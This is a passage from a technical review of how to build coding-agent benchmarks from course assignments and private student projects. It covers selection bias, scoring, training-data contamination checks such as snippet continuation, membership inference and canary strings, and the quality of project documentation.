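Feng and colleagues removed most homework and many larger projects from their pool because Codex excelled at them. This table covers only the 20 tasks that remain, about 2% of the original pool, so it does not show that agents fail five out of six course assignments in general.

Removing the tasks that an agent solves lowers its score even if the agent does not change at all. Suppose that an agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*. Researchers run it once on every task and keep only the tasks that it fails. If they run it again on those, its expected score is

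*Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)*

The agent's expected score on the filtered tasks is lower than its average on the full pool unless all the tasks are equally hard. If half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, the agent's average on the full pool is 60%. The filter removes most of the easy tasks, and the expected score on the remaining tasks is 37.5%.

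Feng and colleagues did not apply such a strict rule or report how many assignments Codex solved. To illustrate the difference with guessed numbers, if Codex solved 60% of the pool and had a 15% chance of solving each remaining task, it would score 66% on the whole pool.

The filter also makes it harder to compare models from different companies. It selects tasks on which OpenAI's agent struggled, which puts OpenAI's later models at a disadvantage if they have similar weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 10 of its 60 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 9, so even a small disadvantage could have determined which model scored higher.

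The filter may have left tasks that are less contaminated than the original pool, at least for the model that Codex was using. Codex could have solved assignments with many published solutions partly from memory, and the filter would tend to remove them. But nobody can tell how many assignments dropped out because they were familiar and how many because they were easy.

The pass rates are also low partly because the agents had to get everything right without help. When Feng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the test results and let it try again, its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 55.0% over three rounds. Giving it a human-written plan with no code instead raised the rate to 58.3% in a single round. The gain from seeing test results is not purely due to better programming, since the results can reveal what the grader checks for. Still, the agent was evidently capable of avoiding many of its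 failures, and without help it stopped working after 18 minutes on average.

Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs and found few simple coding mistakes. More often, the agent repeated a command that had already failed, mistook a problem in the environment for a bug in the code, or lost track of an earlier requirement. In their table, only four of the nine models stalled on most tasks before completing 30% of the steps, though they write that most tasks stall this early. Claude Opus 4.6 stalled that early on 38% of tasks.

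### Judging difficulty by how students did

Researchers can also look for hard assignments without using an agent to filter them. For *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with about 2,800 problems from an online judge, a website that undergraduate courses use to test programs automatically. About 100 of these problems required a project with several files. From those, they chose 20 with clear instructions and thorough tests, using records of past submissions to exclude trivial problems. The agent is given part of the code for the easier tasks and starts from nothing on the harder ones.

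The best combination of agent and model in February 2026 was Codex with GPT-5, which scored 77.85 out of 100. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.87, but it had passed only 10% of the tasks in *LongCLI-Bench*.

Much of this gap comes from the scoring. Lu and colleagues base 80% of the score on tests, with partial credit for each one a program passes, and 20% on a language model's review of the code. Agents could also submit a program between 2 and 18 times, depending on the problem, and read the judge's verdict each time. An online judge normally accepts a program only if it passes every test, and by that standard the overall acceptance rate was 27.38%. In *LongCLI-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42% of the required steps, which is closer to its score from Lu and colleagues than the 10% pass rate is. The rest of the gap may reflect harder tasks, the Codex filter or the lack of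 feedback.

Starting from nothing lowered scores sharply for some combinations of model and coding tool. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Codex, the part of the score that comes from running the program fell from 66 on the easier tasks to 32 on the harder ones. With GPT-5 in Codex, it fell only from 79 to 69. Most student projects begin from nothing or from a small template, so results on repairing an existing program may be weak evidence of how well an agent could have written it.

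### Semester-long labs with the tests in view

The course projects in *LoopsBench* are larger. Li and colleagues collected 112 university projects and kept 57, requiring that the handout allow at least two and a half months for the work and that the solution reach a minimum size. The projects include compilers, databases, operating systems and small game engines. Another 55 tasks come from open-source projects and from research papers that build on one another, so the benchmark coincidentally also has 112 tasks in total.

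Neither requirement depends on how well an agent does, so the scores do not have the bias that comes from removing solved tasks. Li and colleagues divide each project into units that build on one another. In a compiler, for example, the part that reads the source code has to work before the part that generates machine code can. A unit counts as ready once all the units it depends on pass their tests, and those tests must keep passing until the end.

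Unlike in SWE-bench, the agent can read the tests. It can also run them, but it does not learn which units the grader has already accepted. In August 2026, the best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, still solved only 28 of 112 tasks (25%), using an outer program that restarted it on the unfinished parts whenever it stopped. Without restarts, it solved 19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 14 tasks with restarts and 10 without.

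One reason for the low scores is that a task counts as completed only if every test passes. If a lab has ten units and an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each right, it completes the whole lab only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Claude Opus 4.7 passed 53% of the tests on average, about twice the percentage of tasks it completed. A student would often have received partial credit for the same work.

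Results also depended heavily on the scaffold. With restarts, GPT-5.4 solved 18.75% of the tasks when run in Codex but 7.14% in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. Kiro and Cursor also produced different results when they wrote tests using the same model. About half of the tasks in *LoopsBench* are not coursework, so its total of 25% does not measure performance on university labs alone.

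Li and colleagues use the low scores to argue that memorization is not the main reason for the agents' successes. If it were, they say, the best agents would do much better on well-known labs whose material is public. They add that remembering a fragment is not enough, because the agent has to keep many connected parts working over a long run.

The second point is convincing, though limited. The first is weaker, because a low total does not show where the successes came from. If the 28 solved tasks were mostly famous labs with published solutions, memorization could have contributed to nearly all of them, and the total would still be 25%. A better check would compare tasks older than a model's training cutoff with newer ones. Li and colleagues describe this comparison but report only the overall figure, and they list contamination among the study's limitations.

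### How much of a course assignment is already public

A well-known assignment may have far more published solutions than a student project, simply because more people have done it. If each of *n* students publishes a solution with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one solution is public is

*1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

If a course sets the same lab to 300 students a year for ten years and 1% of them publish their work, there will be about 30 public solutions on average, and the chance that there are none is practically zero. If four students write a project together and each has the same 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that it becomes public is about 4%. But students are more willing to publish a project they are proud of. If each of the four has a 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that it becomes public rises to 34%, so a student project is safer than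 a reused lab only if the students actually kept it private.

The number of copies also matters, because a model trained on 30 solutions to one lab has had much more opportunity to learn the answer than a model trained on one team's expense tracker.

Feng and colleagues are only partly right to say that their use of assignments reduces the contamination risk of tasks taken from GitHub. They did not take tasks directly from popular repositories, but they say all of the material was either publicly available or put together by hand.

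To make recall harder, Feng and colleagues renamed variables, functions and files and rewrote the background stories. They also wrote the tests from the new instructions without looking at the solution. The new names probably help, since renaming alone lowered agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified by several points. But a lab assignment that asks for a particular kind of file system is still recognizable after renaming.

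Another approach is to use assignments that instructors have kept private. *SysEduBench*, sys-intelligence's benchmark for computer systems courses, has two parts. SysExam tests a model on exam questions. In SysLab, an agent writes and debugs code in an isolated environment, and each course's original tests grade the result. As of June 2026, the project had both a public and a private repository, so that lecturers could contribute exams and labs without publishing them. The scores are on a separate online leaderboard.

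sys-intelligence divides the public tasks by how carefully people have checked them. A verified task needs a working reference solution, a reviewer's approval and trial runs with several models. Community tasks, which instructors can add with less effort, need only a valid setup and working tests, but their results also count on the leaderboard.

The public labs have the same weakness as those in *LoopsBench*. An earlier version, sys-intelligence's *Course Lab Benchmark*, showed contributors how to add a task using a lab on MapReduce, a method for processing data on many computers, and the instructions link to that lab on a public MIT website. The leaderboard can add to the problem because it includes the full record of every run, which contains another solution whenever an agent solves a public lab.

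If an instructor keeps a lab in a private repository and shares it only with the class, its handout and tests are unlikely to be in any training data. But the instructor cannot be sure that earlier students never published their solutions. A new lab that no class has done yet avoids this problem, as does a student project whose few authors can all confirm that they never published it.

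## How are student projects chosen, and how can one check that a model has not seen them?

A student project used as test material needs confirmation from every author, and it also has to run and be large enough to give an agent something to do. There seems to be no published procedure for choosing private student projects. The closest example is a set of 15 multi-file programs for which Tabassum and colleagues required identifiable components and "meaningful business logic". A researcher who wants stricter rules has to adapt them from benchmarks that use public or company code.

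### Who wrote the code, when, and who could see it

The researcher first needs the names of everyone who wrote code for the project, because only they know where copies of it went, and they must all consent to the use of their work. This excludes any project with an author who cannot be reached.

The researcher also needs the dates of the code, to compare them with the models' training cutoffs. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested agents on tasks from four private company codebases and on programming contest problems. To be eligible, a contest problem had to be newer than the training data of every model in the study. The latest training cutoff was January 31, 2026, and Arjmandi added a buffer of 30 days, which gave March 2. In general, code from date *d* is eligible if

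*d > max(c₁, …, cₖ) + b*

where *c₁* to *cₖ* are the cutoffs of the models and *b* is the buffer. For a student project, *d* should be the date of the oldest code. A project that a team began in February 2026 and submitted in June would fail Arjmandi's rule.

The cutoffs have to come from the companies' documentation, because models are unreliable sources for their own cutoffs. When Arjmandi's software repeatedly asked a DeepSeek model for its cutoff, it gave July 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. The rule also holds only for the exact models in the list. The study used Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the similarly named Flash-Lite had a cutoff in March 2026, so an unnoticed switch to Flash-Lite would have removed the assurance that the model had not seen the projects.

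Commit dates can mislead too. A student who pastes a login page from a 2022 tutorial into a 2026 project creates a new commit with old code in it.

Every new model has a later training cutoff, so in the long run, keeping a project out of training data depends on whether its code was ever public. A repository that is private now may have been public before, and on GitHub, forks of a public repository (copies made by other users) stay public when the owner makes the original private. A strict rule therefore excludes any project that was ever public or that started as a fork of public code.

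### Whether the program is large enough, and whether it runs

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents rebuild entire Python libraries from a description, illustrates the criteria researchers usually use to select public code. Each library must have between 300 and 120,000 lines, at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, an update within the past three years, and tests that its existing code passes. The size limits exclude trivial projects and those too large for current agents to process.

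A semester project would probably meet the size limits, but its line count may include a lot of code the team didn't write. The number of files also matters, because an agent has nothing to search for in a program with only one.

The star rule doesn't work for private code because the public can't see it to star it. The rule is meant to find mature, reliable projects, and an instructor could use grades for that instead. But choosing only projects with good grades would remove much of the messy code that makes student work different from popular open-source software.

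The program also has to install and start on a clean machine, or the grader cannot run tests. This excludes projects that depend on an expired account with a map or payment service, or on a database that existed only on one student's laptop. Ambitious projects are more likely to have such dependencies. Researchers can repair the broken parts, but then the agent works on a slightly different program from the one the students wrote. Tabassum and colleagues kept each repository in its original form, including configuration files and any existing tests.

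A project's existing tests help show whether an agent has broken something. But requiring projects to have tests favors careful teams and may exclude much student work, so researchers may prefer to write the tests themselves when they turn a project into a task.

Rules about programming language and domain keep the grading manageable and the test set varied. If half the teams in a course build booking systems and there is no cap on similar projects, the test set mostly measures how well agents handle booking systems.

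### The case against coursework

Some researchers deliberately exclude coursework. In *CODE2BENCH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built coding tasks from recent functions in public repositories. They accepted only repositories with at least 500 stars, a recent commit, a test suite and a permissive license, and sampled from ten domains to keep any one field from dominating. They then removed every repository with a word such as "assignment", "course" or "leetcode" in its description or README, because these repositories usually contain toy problems unlike production code.

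This reason is sound for weekly exercises, since one can learn little about maintaining software from a solution to a sorting exercise. The reason is weaker for a program that a team built over a semester, with user accounts, a database and several kinds of users. The filter also relies on labels, so it would remove a professional system for managing university courses but keep a student's final project whose README contains none of the filtered words. The star rule probably excludes most student work anyway.

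The distinction also matters less for Code2Bench than for an agent test, because its tasks are single functions, on average 14 to 21 lines long, that do not depend on the rest of the project. A function that short from a student project could be much like one from a company. The two kinds of project differ more in how their parts fit together.

Zhang and colleagues could be strict because they began with about 1.17 million Python functions. They ended up with 411 tasks, or about one in 2,800. A researcher who has only the projects from a single course has to choose each selection rule more carefully.

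### Sixty projects reduced to ten

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher collects 60 team projects from a software engineering course, 15 per year from 2023 to 2026, and applies seven rules in order.

| Rule | Removed | Left | What the rule favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors reachable and willing | 9 | 51 | Recent classes |
| Never public, and no public copies | 14 | 37 | Teams less eager to show their work |
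| At least 1,000 lines by the team itself, in ten or more files | 7 | 30 | Large projects, perhaps with more model-written code |
| Installs and starts on a clean machine | 8 | 22 | Programs with few outside services |
| Has tests, and they pass | 6 | 16 | Careful teams |
| Python, JavaScript or TypeScript | 3 | 13 | Web applications |
| At most two projects of the same kind | 3 | 10 | Unusual ideas |

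The rule against public code removes the most projects, and not at random. Suppose the instructor rated 17 of the 51 projects as strong, and 8 of those 17 teams had published their code, compared with 6 of the other 34. Excluding the published projects would lower the share of strong ones from 33% to 24%. The rules on installation and tests probably raise it again. Even if the share returned to 33%, the set would not be representative, because all the strong projects in it would be unpublished.

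The number of projects each rule removes also depends on the order in which the rules are applied. A project that was once public and doesn't install counts only under the rule that comes first, so the table understates how many of the 60 would fail to install. The researcher can avoid this by checking every rule for every project, but that takes far longer. Starting with rules that take a minute to check, such as the language, saves time.

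### Teammates' copies and starter code

In a team project, each member usually has a full copy of the code. One may later upload it to a personal account to show to employers, under a new name and without the original history. Searching for the original repository's name would not find this copy, so it is better to search for text that is unlikely to exist anywhere else, such as an odd function name, a long error message or a misspelled comment.

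A search can miss a copy that was public for a month and then deleted. The researcher therefore has to ask every team member whether the code was ever public, including in a portfolio or a later project, because one member cannot answer for the others.

Researchers can also compare private material with known public datasets. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks experts wrote for it, compared each task with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets. The researchers matched commits and task identifiers, measured how similar the texts and code were in meaning, and had a language model review the closest pairs. They found no duplicates, though a minority of the tasks concerned the same component as a public task. This comparison covers other benchmarks but not the rest of the web. For a student project, it would be more useful to search a large open training set such as The Stack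 v2. A match would show that models trained on that set had access to the code, but finding no match would not rule out that the code is in training data that companies keep secret.

The instructor's starter code may also be public. If the starter files are still available, the researcher can compare them with each project and count only the lines that the team added or changed. The researcher should also exclude files that a framework generated and copies of outside libraries. In a web project with 12,000 lines, the students might have written 3,000.

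If nobody has kept the starter code, the researcher can partly reconstruct it by comparing the projects. Passages that appear in nearly all teams' repositories probably came from the instructor or a common tool. The researcher then has to avoid tasks that mostly concern this shared code. A license filter would not solve the problem, since *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* notes that all large open training sets contain significant amounts of copied code, even across licenses.

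### Code that language models wrote

Recent student projects may contain a lot of code written by language models. *Amplifiers or Equalizers?* (Kataoka, Li and Matsuno, 2026) compares two classes that took the same third-year course with the same instructors. At the end of the course, each student spent five weeks building an application alone. The 48 students in 2024 mostly used the free version of ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and the 46 students in 2025 mostly used the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro.

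The average application size rose from 9.56 to 30.13 function points, which measure how much a program does rather than how many lines it has. The median rose from 8 to 29.5. Across all students, programming skill correlated only weakly with program size, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Kataoka and colleagues did not measure how much of the code came from a model, but better models are the most obvious explanation for a threefold increase. The classes may have differed in other ways, and team projects may follow a different pattern.

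These figures also suggest a problem with setting a minimum project size. If a researcher required 20 function points, more than half of the 2025 projects would qualify, but well under half of the 2024 projects. A minimum size would therefore favor the year in which students had the stronger model, and probably the projects with the most model-written code.

Such code can be familiar to a model that has never trained on the project. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from those to which it assigns a high probability, so its own code is highly predictable to it. Perplexity is a standard measure of this. For a text of *T* tokens, it is

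*PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁))*

where *p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)* is the probability that the model assigns to token *k* after reading the tokens before it. If a model assigns each token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. At 0.8 per token, it is 1.25.

Code written by one model probably also has a low perplexity for other models, since they are trained on much of the same public code. An agent working on a project with such code may correctly guess what the files and functions are called and how they fit together. It could then skip much of the searching that made agents slower and less successful when Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified. A private project can therefore be more familiar to an agent than its history suggests, even without contamination.

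Students can also expose their code by sending it to an AI tool. *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026) includes the record of a ChatGPT bot commenting on a student team's files in May 2024. *Learning to Code with Context* (2025) describes a university programming project in which staff asked students to treat freely available AI tools as useful aids for coding and documentation. The same university plans to run its own AI tutor locally for data protection reasons. Whether a company trains on code that users send depends on its terms and on each account's settings. A team that never published its project may still have pasted most of it into a chatbot, so the researcher has to ask about both publication and chatbot use.

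No year is ideal for choosing projects. Projects written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 contain little or no model-written code, but they are older than the training cutoffs of current models, so a model could have seen them unless they stayed private. Projects from 2026 may be newer than a model's training data, but language models may have written much of the code.

### Asking a model to continue the code

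Researchers can also look for signs of exposure in the model's own output. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DEVOPS-GYM*, did this to choose public Java and Go repositories for a benchmark of software maintenance work. They took 20 snippets from each repository's build, configuration and test files, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and had it write the next 50. They counted a snippet as high-risk if the continuation met any of these conditions:

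- its edit similarity to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.7;
- more than 30 tokens matched from the start (two of the five measures are versions of this);
- the longest passage in common was more than 30 tokens;
- its BLEU score, which measures the overlap of short word sequences, was above 0.5.

If at least 20% of the snippets were high-risk, Tang and colleagues rejected the repository.

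The results differed greatly between the two models they tested. For fastjson2, a Java library, the rate was 73% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with GPT-4o. For beego, a Go web framework, it was 56% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0% with GPT-4o. Of the 19 repositories in their table, only four are below 20% when judged by the higher of the two models' rates, and 11 are when judged by the average.

A low rate is weak evidence that a model has not trained on the code. GPT-4o's rate was zero for six of the repositories, including the website generator Hugo. These are popular public projects, so GPT-4o has very probably trained on them. Evertz and colleagues got a similar result with well-known C and C++ projects.

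A high rate does not prove exposure either. Even the cleanest repositories had high-risk snippets (10% for JUnit), which Tang and colleagues attribute to common patterns in public code. They chose build and configuration files because these are less likely to be in general training data, but such files are also highly standardized, and in student projects they may come straight from a template. Snippets from the team's own program logic would be a better choice, excluding passages written by a model, since a model can easily continue those without having seen them.

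Twenty snippets are also a small sample. If a model can recite a share *q* of all possible snippets, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen snippets reveals this is

*(1 − q)ⁿ*

With *q* = 0.1 and *n* = 20, the chance is 12%. Some samples were apparently smaller than 20 snippets, since the 56% for beego is exactly 0.5625, or 9 out of 16, which is not possible with 20.

Researchers can improve the check by also running it on a project that the model cannot have seen, such as one from the same course written after the cutoff. If the model correctly continues 10% of the snippets from each project, it is probably relying on common patterns. A much higher rate for the older project would be a reason to exclude it.

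### Estimating from probabilities whether a text was in training

Membership inference uses a model's token probabilities, sometimes together with other signals, to estimate whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version assumes that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Other methods use only the least probable tokens, or compare the text's probability with those of slightly altered versions.

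The 2026 Poisoned Chalice competition tested how well this works for whole code files. The organizers used open models whose training data is known, so they could check every answer. They took the seen files from the training data and the unseen files from a collection that excludes even near copies of that data. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups by their words alone, and kept only the files it misclassified. Otherwise a method could succeed by detecting that one group was newer or about different topics.

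The organizers scored the methods by AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen seen file higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The winning method, SERSEM, reached 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum, which participants could not use during development. The other four methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61. SERSEM gives less weight to standard syntax and more to comments, long names and other traces of a human author. It also uses the model's internal activations, so it requires full access to the model.

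An AUC of 0.77 is less useful than it may sound. If the scores of seen and unseen files follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen files would catch only about 28% of the seen ones. Suppose that a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has trained on a certain file. If the test does not flag the file, the chance is

*0.05 · 0.72 / (0.05 · 0.72 + 0.95 · 0.95) ≈ 3.8%*

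So a negative result only lowers the estimate from 5% to 3.8%. A positive result raises it to about 23%, which may be enough to exclude the project if there are others to choose from. Combining the scores of all the files in a project should help, since a leaked repository usually leaks as a whole. But the files share authors and a style, so the errors in their scores are not independent.

*Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a method called CGMIA, though in easier conditions. The researchers first fine-tune a "shadow model" on some tasks from a benchmark, so that they know which tasks it has seen. The shadow model then writes five solutions to each seen and unseen task. They train a classifier to distinguish seen from unseen tasks using the solutions' perplexity, their similarity to the reference solution and whether they pass the tests. They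 then apply the classifier to the model they want to investigate.

When Zhao and colleagues created the leak themselves by fine-tuning small models on benchmark tasks, the average AUC was between 0.89 and 0.95 for four models and 0.73 for StarCoder-3B. They acknowledge that fine-tuning probably leaves stronger traces than ordinary training, where a task may appear only once among billions of other texts.

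They also tried CGMIA on a real leak, the 108 APPS problems that Zhou and colleagues had found in StarCoder's training data. It identified 65% to 69% of them, depending on the shadow model. But its precision was only 0.59 to 0.64, so it also flagged roughly 40 to 50 of the 108 other problems in the test. Some of those may be unconfirmed leaks, but rejecting a student project on the basis of a CGMIA result alone would be risky.

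Model-written code makes false alarms more likely. Zhao and colleagues point out that perplexity mainly reflects how familiar a model is with common patterns. A method that relies on perplexity could therefore flag a project that students wrote with ChatGPT as training data, even if no copy left their private repository.

### Which checks work on commercial models

Many agent tests use commercial models, which offer only limited access. CGMIA needs the probabilities of the tokens a model generates. OpenAI and Google provide these for some models, but not every company does. SERSEM cannot run on a model whose weights are secret.

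| Check | What it needs | Possible with commercial models? | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing dates | The model's cutoff and the date of the oldest code | Yes, if the company states the cutoff | Older code that students copied in |
| Searching for copies | Distinctive passages and a public code search | Yes | Deleted copies and secret training data |
| Continuing snippets | The ability to send text to the model | Yes | Code that the model has learned from but cannot recite |
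| CGMIA | Token probabilities, tasks with reference solutions, and a shadow model | Sometimes | About a third of the known leaks in the StarCoder test |
| SERSEM | The model's internal activations | No | Many seen files, unless the threshold allows many false alarms |
| Looking for a canary string | A unique marker in the code | Yes | Leaks from before someone added the marker |

A canary string is a random sequence of characters that researchers place in private material. If a model later produces it, the material has leaked. Arjmandi put canaries in the company tasks but did not test whether the models would produce them, and claims privacy only as far as documented training cutoffs and the code's private origin can establish it. A canary added to a finished student project can reveal only leaks that happen after it was added, since earlier copies do not contain it.

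The strongest evidence that a commercial model has not seen a project is usually a reliable date showing that the code was written after the model's training cutoff, or a full account from everyone who wrote the code of where it has been stored or shared. Checking the model's output can reveal exposure that they forgot or did not know about, but finding no sign of exposure adds little evidence that the model has not seen the code.

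Checks on the model's output can themselves expose the projects, because they send private code to the company that trains the model. The main test sends even more code. Researchers who want to reuse the projects with later models should first find out whether the company keeps the code or trains on it, and should send only as many snippets as the check requires.

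## What documentation does a project need, and how does it become a graded task?

A selected project is still only a program, often with a thin README. To test an agent on it, the researcher needs a task and enough information for the agent to do it. The model may already know some of that information if the project is famous, but for a private project, anything the agent can't work out from the code has to be in the documents or the task text. Otherwise, the agent may fail because of a missing instruction rather than a lack of skill.

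### What the agent cannot remember

In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how much models know about well-known projects without looking at them. They asked four models 528 questions about the code of ten Python projects from SWE-bench, including Django, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.50 without the repository and 0.86 with the code but no comments or documentation. Restoring the documentation added less than 0.01. On 100 other questions about matters explained in the documentation, the models averaged 0.63 without the repository, 0.86 with only the code, and 0.93 with the documentation restored.

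The scores without a repository are somewhat inflated, because a third of each score rewards naming specific files and functions. Even so, the models clearly remembered a lot. On a private student project, they could only guess from similar programs. Documentation may also raise scores there by more than the 0.07 it added on the second set of questions, since the models had probably trained on the documentation that Zhang and colleagues deleted.

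For coding tasks, the measured benefit of general project documentation is small. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested context files, which are instructions for agents stored in the repository. On 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories, context files written by a model had no significant effect on the resolve rate. When all other documentation was deleted, such files raised the rate by 2.7% on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit in three Python repositories, though its data could not rule out a gain of up to about 10 to 15 percentage points. Agents also do not always consult documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that Claude Code used some in 63% of the sessions analyzed and Codex in 37%.

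The task text seems to matter much more. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the issue descriptions in a set of SWE-bench tasks, adding details such as the steps to reproduce a bug and the expected behavior. GPT-5.2 then resolved 70.8% of the tasks, up from 57.0%, and the smaller Qwen3-30B resolved 46.9%, up from 30.3%. The code had not changed, so many of the earlier failures were probably due to unclear requests. Some of the gain could come from hints, because the rewriting model had seen the reference solutions. Gloaguen and colleagues found no such hints when they read their own 138 tasks.

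### Checking the documents

The setup instructions have to work on a clean machine. Even active public projects often fail this check. For *EnvBench*, Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues (2025) wrote simple scripts that install whatever a repository's configuration files list. The scripts fully set up 62 of 391 Python repositories (15.9%) and 309 of 977 Java and Kotlin repositories (31.6%). The Python standard was strict, since a single missing package counted as a failure. But all of these projects had at least ten contributors and 1,000 commits, and a student project is unlikely to be better maintained.

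Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, give a useful list of README errors: missing or incorrect dependencies, faulty commands, wrong file paths, steps in the wrong order and incompatible versions. They planted such errors in the READMEs of 323 repositories. The best combination of agent and model in 2025 got 22.9% of the environments working, although agents often recognized the type of error. Current agents would probably do better, but a researcher testing bug fixing should still repair the README first, or a broken installation will count as a failed bug fix.

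Whoever checks the instructions should follow them literally, because an experienced programmer can easily correct a mistake without mentioning it. Kuang and colleagues chose a weak model to confirm that their planted errors broke the setup, since a stronger one might have corrected the errors without reporting them.

The researcher also has to compare the requirements with the code. Student teams usually write requirements at the start of the semester and drop some features before the deadline, so a document may list a PDF export that nobody built. For each requirement, the researcher can note which lines of code implement it, or that none do. When the requirements and the code conflict, only the team or the instructor can say which is right.

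The documentation also needs to cover interfaces, meaning the names, inputs, outputs and error codes that other code relies on. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), agents had to rebuild files using documentation generated automatically by a tool called OpenWiki. In one case the documentation left out a helper function that the tests import, so the rebuilt file failed before any test could run. OpenAI found the same kind of fault in SWE-bench Verified, where a test required a function name that the task did not specify.

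Finally, the text must not give away the solution. A to-do list in the repository might name the faulty function, and a bug report might include a suggested fix. This requirement limits how much detail the researcher can add to satisfy the other checks. A reasonable rule is to state everything that a user or another program could observe, without saying which lines to change.

### 128 repositories reviewed, two kept

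Researchers can avoid much of this work by accepting only well-documented projects, but few will qualify. In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability*, Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested whether models can match passages of documentation to the code they describe. The latest training cutoff among their models was April 2024, so they searched GitHub for projects created after May 1, 2024. They sorted these by stars and read the documentation of 128 repositories, looking for clear, comprehensive text with strong links to the code. They kept two: Unity Catalog, which manages data and AI assets, and Crawl4AI, a web crawler.

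Alor and colleagues chose the best two and do not say how many others would have been acceptable, so 1.6% is not a pass rate. Still, the same share of 60 student projects would be about one.

Such strictness makes the results cleaner but less representative. The best model reached an F1 score of about 80% on each project, but that score doesn't indicate how well it would handle the half-finished README of a typical repository. Alor and colleagues also removed passages that had no link to any code, such as an invitation to sign up for a newsletter, although these are common in real documentation. In a test of coding agents, selecting for good documentation would also select for easier code if teams that document well also write tidier code.

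Gloaguen and colleagues accepted poor documentation and repaired the task text. Some of their pull requests had no description, so they had a model write one in a standard format. They were strict in other ways, and ended up with 138 tasks from 5,694 pull requests. Repairing the task text seems the better approach for student projects. The researcher can leave the team's documents as they are, put everything the agent needs into the task text, and rate each project's documentation so that readers can compare scores on well and poorly documented projects.

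### Can a model write the missing documents?

Having a model write the documents from the code would save a lot of work. Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, tried this at the University of Duisburg-Essen with two programs. One was a web application for hiring a personal driver, with about 24,000 lines, which students wrote in a practical bachelor's course. The other was the desktop client of the messaging service Mattermost, with about 28,000 lines. GPT-5.4-mini drafted requirements from excerpts of the code and then searched the rest of the code for evidence. Doctoral students judged whether the program met each requirement and marked problems in the wording.

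The model was supposed to write 155 of the requirements without such problems, but 38 of them (24.5%) had at least one. The most common was packing several demands into one requirement, followed by passive sentences that hide who does what, and ambiguity. Korn and colleagues stress that these are warning signs and not confirmed defects. The judgments were also shaky. When a second person rated the same requirements, the agreement was only 0.213 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

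*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases on which two people agree and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 62% by chance, kappa is 0.21. Two of the researchers therefore settled the disagreements using written rules, and the 24.5% comes from this final round.

The model also invented some requirements. The reviewers found no implementation for 6 of 58 supposedly implemented requirements in the student project (10.3%) and 1 of 56 in Mattermost (1.8%). Korn and colleagues suggest that better-maintained code gives a model clearer evidence. But the wording was worse for Mattermost, with problems in 29.3% of requirements compared with 20.0% for the student project. Both differences could be due to chance, and two programs are too few to show an effect of code quality.

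The model failed most clearly when Korn and colleagues asked it for requirements that the program did not meet. They report that reviewers judged 73.8% of these to be already implemented, but their detailed results work out to 38 of 41, or 93%. They appear to have confused the figure with recall, which was also 73.8%. In either case, the model mostly described what the program already did.

This matters for building tasks because a feature request is a requirement that the program doesn't meet yet. If a researcher has a model invent feature requests, many of them could need no work. The researcher can easily check a request by writing a test for the feature and seeing whether it fails on the current code.

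Documentation derived from code can also present a bug as intended behavior. In one task in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, the generated documentation recorded how the old code's behavior depended on order, which was what the agent needed to change. The agent did no better with this documentation than with none.

*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) tested generated design documents by having an agent rebuild 29 small Python libraries from scratch. A model first used a map of each library's files and their dependencies to write a statement of what the users want, a list of requirements and a description of the architecture. The agent received only the statement in one condition and all three documents in the other. In both, it also received the names that the tests import and 30% of the tests. The other 70% were for grading.

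The extra documents made little difference to whether the libraries worked. The agent passed 33.7% of the grading tests without them and 35.8% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 5.8. The step limit may have hidden some of the benefit, since 69% of the runs used all 1,000 permitted steps.

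The structure of the rebuilt libraries did change. Sas and colleagues compared the agent's modules (roughly, its code files) with the original ones, ignoring those whose names they had given to the agent. Precision *P* is the share of the agent's modules that exist in the original, recall *R* is the share of the original's modules that the agent created, and

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

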